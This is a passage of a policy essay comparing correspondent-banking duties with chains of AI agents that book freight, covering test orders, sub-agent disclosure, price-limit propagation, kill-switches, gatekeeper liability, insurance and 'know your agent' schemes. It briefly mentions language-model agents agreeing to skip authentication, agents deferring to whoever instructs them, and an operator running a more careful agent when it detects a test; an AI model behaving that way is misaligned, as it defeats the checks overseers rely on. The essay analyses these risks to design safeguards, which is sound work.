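| Leave on stated criteria | Next time | Next time | Next time | No |

The two duties about nesting, which cause banks so much trouble, would not have prevented the mistake in the freight booking. They protect a correspondent against hidden wrongdoers, but any honest company might make this mistake.

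### Testing B before hiring it

Three companies in the chain have a direct counterparty to check. The manufacturer would check the sourcing company, the sourcing company would check the broker, and the broker would check the shipping line.

A correspondent bank relies mostly on documents and interviews, but the manufacturer can send B test orders. If B loses the price limit in one order out of 50, then 50 test orders have a 64% chance of revealing the fault, and 200 have a 98% chance. If A writes the limit in the test orders the way it does in real ones, the manufacturer would also find that B's software never reads the note. The sourcing company could send C an order with a limit and see whether C treats it as a target. The broker could send D an order priced above its limit.

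If each test order cost 50 cents (an invented figure), 200 would cost $100. The other companies would also have to provide a test mode, or the manufacturer would make 200 real bookings. Agents may update, change tools or switch model providers (*Agent-to-Agent Finance*, 2026), so the manufacturer would need to repeat the test. Testing monthly would cost $1,200 a year, which is 12 cents an order for a manufacturer that places 10,000 orders a year and $600 an order for one that places two.

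The weak version of this duty is a questionnaire, like the one Danske's Estonian branch answered falsely for "U.S. Bank 3". An operator's own Agent Card deserves about as much trust as those answers. Tests are harder to fake, but the sourcing company could still run a more careful version of B whenever it recognised a test, so the manufacturer should make its tests look like ordinary orders and send them without warning. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, verifying what an agent is also can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

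### Naming sub-agents, and finding the unnamed ones

Kolt asks whether a subagent should have to make disclosures only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. One possible answer is to adapt FinCEN's compromise on nested banks. The sourcing company could tell the manufacturer in general terms that it uses freight brokers, and name the broker only before an irrevocable booking.

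This would help if the sub-agent itself were the problem. Suppose C passes the order to a bogus carrier, which takes the money and disappears. A manufacturer that saw the carrier's name beforehand might have looked it up. After an honest mistake, the manufacturer would at least know from the names whose logs to ask for.

The main risk is to the sourcing company, whose customer might go straight to the broker next time. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a registration scheme that would reduce this risk. Each agent that takes economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered entity, an "A-corp", and show its credential when it does business. The counterparty would see the entity but ordinarily not the person or company behind it. Investigators could obtain that identity if they needed it.

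The manufacturer could also limit the length of the chain. IETF's *x402-delegation-binding* (2026), an individual's draft and not a standard, sets a maximum number of links for each grant of authority. A grant with a maximum of 1 can't go beyond the agent that first receives it, while a maximum of 4 would let the freight order reach D but go no further. Banks have no limit as simple as this. Even with a limit, B could reveal the manufacturer's plans by consulting an outside agent without passing on the grant.

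Finding undisclosed sub-agents means looking for indirect signs. The booking confirmation might name a broker the manufacturer has never heard of, or B might start taking a minute to answer requests it used to answer in two seconds. Checking for these signs takes little effort but raises false alarms, since a slow answer may just mean a busy server.

Habib's New York branch missed Al Rajhi's affiliates even though its own head office held the account. In a chain of agents, too, a disclosure helps only if it reaches the people who do the checking. Deutsche Bank lacked a practical procedure for finding nested banks. An instruction to "watch for unusual sub-agents" would be just as little use unless somebody listed the signs and decided what B should have to explain.

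### Passing on the limit, and asking when it is missing

Payment messages carry names because money-laundering controls depend on who is paying. In the freight chain, the limits matter more than the names. Every company would have to pass on the ceiling and any safety warning about lithium batteries in a form that the next agent's software must read.

GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials" that would prove an agent's identity, its delegated authority and its links to an organisation. GLEIF would benefit from wider use of its identifiers, but building on an existing register of companies makes sense. Describing the task is harder than identifying the company. In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for purchases by agents, software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, but product descriptions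 are only informational. A battery warning would presumably be informational too, so nothing would force an agent to act on it.

The old MT 202 payment message, which let banks leave out the customer's name, shows why these fields must be compulsory. IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft, would add a record of each delegation to an access token, but it makes the delegator's signature optional, so the companies with the most to hide could likewise leave out their signatures.

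The easiest safeguard to code is for C and D to reject any order without a price limit. A customer who wants no limit would have to enter "unlimited". This check would have stopped the booking if B dropped the limit or A hid it in a note, but B could get past it by inventing a figure.

When D rejects an order, it should ask C for the limit. C would ask B, B would ask A, and A would answer "$10,000", all of which might take a few seconds. Banks usually request information after a payment is complete, but agents can ask beforehand. If C has treated the limit as a target, it may assure D that everything is in order, so D should insist on an answer signed by A. This duty doesn't help if D ignores limits, because D then has no reason to ask.

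The agents may also fail to ask. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large difference in rank can keep a junior crew member from voicing a concern. They suggest that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge an order because models tend to please and obey whoever instructs them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which agents built on language models could verify each other's identities but occasionally agreed to skip authentication. Ordinary code should therefore send the question about price, because agents can't persuade it to skip that step.

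FBME could refuse Deutsche's requests because refusing had no consequences. In the freight chain, the rule would have to be that a booking cannot go ahead if a request goes unanswered.

### When to stop using an agent

The manufacturer could decide in advance to suspend the sourcing company if B loses more than one limit in 1,000 orders, refuses to name a sub-agent before an irrevocable booking, or can't produce a log within two days. The sourcing company and the broker would set similar terms for their own suppliers. These rules wouldn't prevent the first $14,000 booking, but they might prevent later ones.

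Deutsche had no such criteria, and kept Danske Estonia as a customer for five years after giving it the worst possible risk score. But strict criteria may lead the manufacturer to drop a supplier that is better than the alternatives, or one that has already fixed its fault. Suspending a supplier and testing it again seems better than banning it permanently.

Ending the relationship with an agent also has to stop the agents further down the chain. Stephen T, an individual respondent to a Financial Stability Board consultation, argues that switching off an agent should also cancel its open sessions, its access to tools and any credentials it delegated to sub-agents, all within a set time. Otherwise C could keep booking freight after the manufacturer dismissed B. The response cites a 2026 survey of 230 American banking professionals in which 34% named "kill-switch" procedures as the area of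 AI risk for which their institution was least prepared.

The criteria should apply to the operator and not only to the agent. When an American bank stopped accepting payments from a shell company at Danske Estonia, the owner carried on through three other accounts. The sourcing company could likewise retire B and offer the same software under another name the same day.

### Where agents differ from banks

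A bank needs a licence, which its correspondent can look up, but anyone can create an agent in seconds and run thousands of copies of it. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million "non-human identities" in companies' systems, which found 144 of them for every human identity. The category includes ordinary software accounts. According to *AgentDID* (2026), existing systems can't reliably recognise an agent as the same one when it moves between organisations or platforms.

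A correspondent bank can obey the ban on shell banks without judging anyone's honesty. A company could follow a similar rule and refuse any agent that has no identifiable operator. Registering operators is much more practical than licensing every copy of their software, although a registered operator may still have no money and run a careless agent.

Bank relationships also last for years, so the cost of checking is spread over many payments and the correspondent learns what normal activity looks like. If the manufacturer hires B only once, it has no earlier orders to compare with this one, and a $100 test could take up a third of a $300 fee. One-off hiring therefore needs either checks that many customers can share or a deposit.

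An operator can record every instruction its agent receives and test copies of the agent without harming anyone, whereas a correspondent bank can't test a copy of the importer. This advantage is large enough that operators should have to meet a higher standard of checking than banks do, at least for mistakes that a test can reveal.

Using the same model for several agents may cancel part of the advantage. Suppose B, C and D each miss a dangerous instruction 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in one case out of 1,000. If they use the same model and always make the same mistakes, all three miss it in one case out of ten, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real agents that share a model would fall between these two cases, because different instructions and tools make them behave differently, but the manufacturer still shouldn't count them as three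 independent checks. An ordinary program that compares two numbers would be a better second check on a price than another language model.

The hardest difference to overcome is that agents can cause many more kinds of harm. Money-laundering controls screen for certain people, sources of money and payment patterns. An agent can overspend, book the wrong port, leak a customer list or lose a safety warning, even when the customer is honest, and there is no equivalent of a sanctions list for these harms. Banking duties can help establish who is in the chain and whether they answer questions, but judging whether a booking is sensible requires knowledge of freight.

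### Penalising a party that could have stopped it

Banks carry out these duties partly because regulators can punish them for other people's crimes. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) calls this gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Accountants who sign a company's accounts are a standard example. In an agent chain, the gatekeeper might be the payment company, since a dishonest agent usually needs someone to move the money.

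Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for such liability. The table applies them to a payment company, first for the $14,000 mistake and then for the bogus carrier.

| Condition | $14,000 mistake | Bogus carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct that workable penalties can't deter | No, since the manufacturer can sue known companies | Yes, if nobody can find the operator |
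| Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or too weak | Probably, since the payment company doesn't bear the overspend | Partly, since payment companies already fight fraud |
| The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Only if the ceiling reaches the payment company | Partly, since the carrier can ask for payment by another route |
| The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost | Yes for the price, no for a wrong port | Yes, if checking for a registered operator is enough |

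Payment companies already have some incentive to prevent fraud. According to Visa data reported in VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the company prevented $40 billion of fraud in the year to September 2023. The case for a new penalty is therefore strongest where the loss falls on someone other than the payment company and its customers.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone monitors a client closely over a long relationship. A correspondent bank has to fill all three. The bouncer role suits agents best, because software can check a registration or a spending limit on every transaction. A payment company that deals with B only once is unlikely to be a useful chaperone.

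Companies that rent out computing power are another possible gatekeeper, but they see even less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes making them help regulators enforce rules on AI. They can tell what type of work a customer is running and how much computing it uses, without reading confidential data. That may be enough to spot the training of a very large model, but it would not reveal a missing price limit.

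*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes the known weaknesses of gatekeepers. They may care more about escaping liability than about preventing harm, they earn fees from the clients they are supposed to police, and they can leave gaps when several of them work on one transaction. Deutsche wanted to keep the rest of Danske's business, which is a good example of dependence on fees.

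Tuch examines a remedy that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels took from anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion to a regulator and would receive immunity in return. It is difficult to decide how broad that immunity should be. If it is narrow, a gatekeeper that reports must still investigate, and its report may count as evidence that it noticed a warning sign. If it is broad, the gatekeeper can report its suspicion and stop looking. A payment company with broad immunity might report every unusual agent and process the payments anyway.

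Tuch supports the proposal despite this, and also suggests encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information. This would suit agent chains well. A's record contains a $10,000 limit but no final price, and C's contains a $14,000 price but no limit. Neither record looks suspicious until someone compares them and sees that the price exceeded the limit.

Competition can also make gatekeepers too strict, as Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation. Suppose two banks check customers at a sensible level. If one becomes stricter, some money launderers move to the other, which then has to become stricter as well. Both end up spending more and have roughly the same customers. Huang treats de-risking as an extreme form of this, which harms people who lose access to banking. Two payment networks that compete to look safe could shut out agents in the same way.

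A penalty for skipping a specific check would limit the problem. *How to Count AIs* suggests joint liability for businesses that fail to verify an agent's registration. A business would know exactly what it had to check and would not have to do more. But the rule would not help anyone harmed by a properly registered agent.

### Making the first operator pay, or insure

Strict liability would compensate more people. The first operator would pay for whatever went wrong in the chain, however careful it had been. The manufacturer would pay the injured dockworker, because its agent A started the chain. For the $4,000 overspend, the rule has to start with the first outside company, because otherwise the manufacturer would be claiming from itself.

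Unlike gatekeeper liability, direct liability doesn't require anyone to decide what the sourcing company should have checked. The company can choose the cheapest way to avoid losses, whether by testing brokers or by replacing B with a simple order form. Gatekeeper liability works better when the first operator has vanished or has no money. Tuch argues more generally that it should supplement direct liability, and only where the two together deter wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. In the freight chain, direct liability should come first.

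In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy proposed a compromise on liability for securities fraud. Banks, accountants and lawyers who help a company sell shares would be strictly liable, but only for a percentage of the company's damages, with the percentage agreed and disclosed in advance. The law would set a minimum, perhaps 1% to 5%. He argued that letting these gatekeepers defend themselves by proving due diligence makes them spend money on building the defence and raises barriers to new competitors.

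If a payment company accepted 10% on these terms, it would owe $400 when a court made the sourcing company pay $4,000, and $100,000 when the bill was $1 million. This would give it some reason to turn away reckless operators, but not to fear ruin from one bad agent. However, Partnoy's formula uses the amount the main wrongdoer actually pays, so if the sourcing company is bankrupt and pays nothing, the payment company would owe the dockworker nothing either.

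Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, would cover losses even when the operator responsible is bankrupt. If checks reduce failures to one order in 200 and each failure costs $4,000, the insurer must charge $20 an order plus its expenses. It would probably charge more to operators that don't test their agents, and so become a gatekeeper itself. A flat premium would not reward operators for being careful.

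Shared models are a problem for insurers too. An insurer that covers 10,000 orders a day at this failure rate should expect about 50 claims, or $200,000, and on most days between 36 and 64 claims if failures are independent. If a faulty update to a popular model makes one order in ten fail, the insurer faces 1,000 claims and $4 million in a single day. Insurers might exclude such events or demand large reserves, which would make the cover less useful or more expensive, and a legal requirement to insure works only if somebody will sell the insurance.

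### "Know your agent" schemes

Payment networks have begun to check agents without waiting for new laws. This is usually called "know your agent", after the banks' "know your customer".

An agent must pass Visa's vetting for trust and reliability before it can use Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, according to VentureBeat. It then signs its requests, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar* describes the aim as linking an identified customer to the agent, the payment credential and the limits of the agent's authority.

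Mastercard announced a similar scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. According to product documentation quoted in PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, "only registered agents can transact". For purchases between machines, Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* lets a business approve a plan with a fixed spending limit, which a program on a blockchain records. The agent then pays suppliers with digital vouchers.

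These schemes handle the first banking duty reasonably well and part of the fourth, because the merchant learns that a reputable company has checked the agent that is paying. They do much less about the agents behind it. In *Verifiable Intent*, the chain runs from the payment provider to the user and then to a single agent, and the specification leaves out dispute resolution. If C were a registered agent, D could recognise it without learning anything about B.

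Payment networks also control only payments, not commitments to pay. If D accepts an irrevocable booking and invoices later, blocking the $14,000 payment still leaves the manufacturer owing it. To prevent the loss, the check has to happen before D confirms the booking.

Researchers' versions of "know your agent" go beyond identification. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* divides it into five checks, including what the agent can do, what it may spend, and "recourse", meaning who can pause the agent, dispute its actions or put things right. Recourse is probably the most valuable of these to the manufacturer, because a verified name is of little use if nobody at the sourcing company responds when there is a problem. It also costs operators more than registration does, because they have to keep someone available.

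Agents still face a different process at each service. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for verifying agents, including Vouched's "know your agent" service and HUMAN Security's AgenticTrust, use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities. KYAPay, a protocol described in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), is meant to make one check reusable. It puts verified identity claims and payment information in a single token, so an agent can sign up with a new service and pay for it in one step. This would reduce the cost of one-off hiring, though the service would still have to trust whoever did the original check.

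### Whether small operators would be shut out

A platform that vets agents faces the same kind of fixed costs that lead correspondent banks to drop small banks. If vetting and monitoring an operator costs $5,000 a year and the platform earns 50 cents an order, it breaks even on an operator with 10,000 orders a year. An operator with 500 orders brings in only $250, so the platform loses money on it even if its agent makes no mistakes.

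Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has already published a small list of "signed agents" that it recognises. Its *The age of agents* names four products in the first group: ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are useful but objects that Cloudflare's design lets the company both judge agents and control their access to websites. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift from Guardian to Gatekeeper* makes a similar complaint about Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers, which collect web pages and don't act for a customer.

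A first group of four products doesn't prove that small operators will stay outside. Goose is open-source software, and Cloudflare has published code that lets a website accept agents from several registries, including ones that others run. Small operators' access depends on whether websites add those registries or keep the default.

The case for strict admission is reasonable. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an organisation that wouldn't accept an unidentified human workforce has the same reason to refuse unidentified agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns, however, that identity systems mustn't become a "walled garden". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because proving who operates an agent can be cheap, though small operators may not be able to afford an assessment of its quality. A platform could admit any agent with an identified operator, cap its early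 transactions at a few hundred dollars, and require the quality assessment only for larger or irrevocable ones.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and requiring agents to identify themselves and their principals. Disclosure would let a small operator correct a mistake or take its business elsewhere, though it wouldn't force the platform to accept the operator. If a platform secretly degrades an agent's access, users may conclude that the agent is bad.

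Exclusion could also produce more hidden sub-agents, which these schemes are least able to detect. A small bank that loses its correspondent can become the customer of a larger respondent, and a small operator could similarly send its work through an approved agent. Cloudflare chose its first signed agents partly because their remote browsers are used by customers, and not necessarily by the companies themselves. Browserbase's signature therefore identifies the company that supplied the browser, but not necessarily whose agent is using it.
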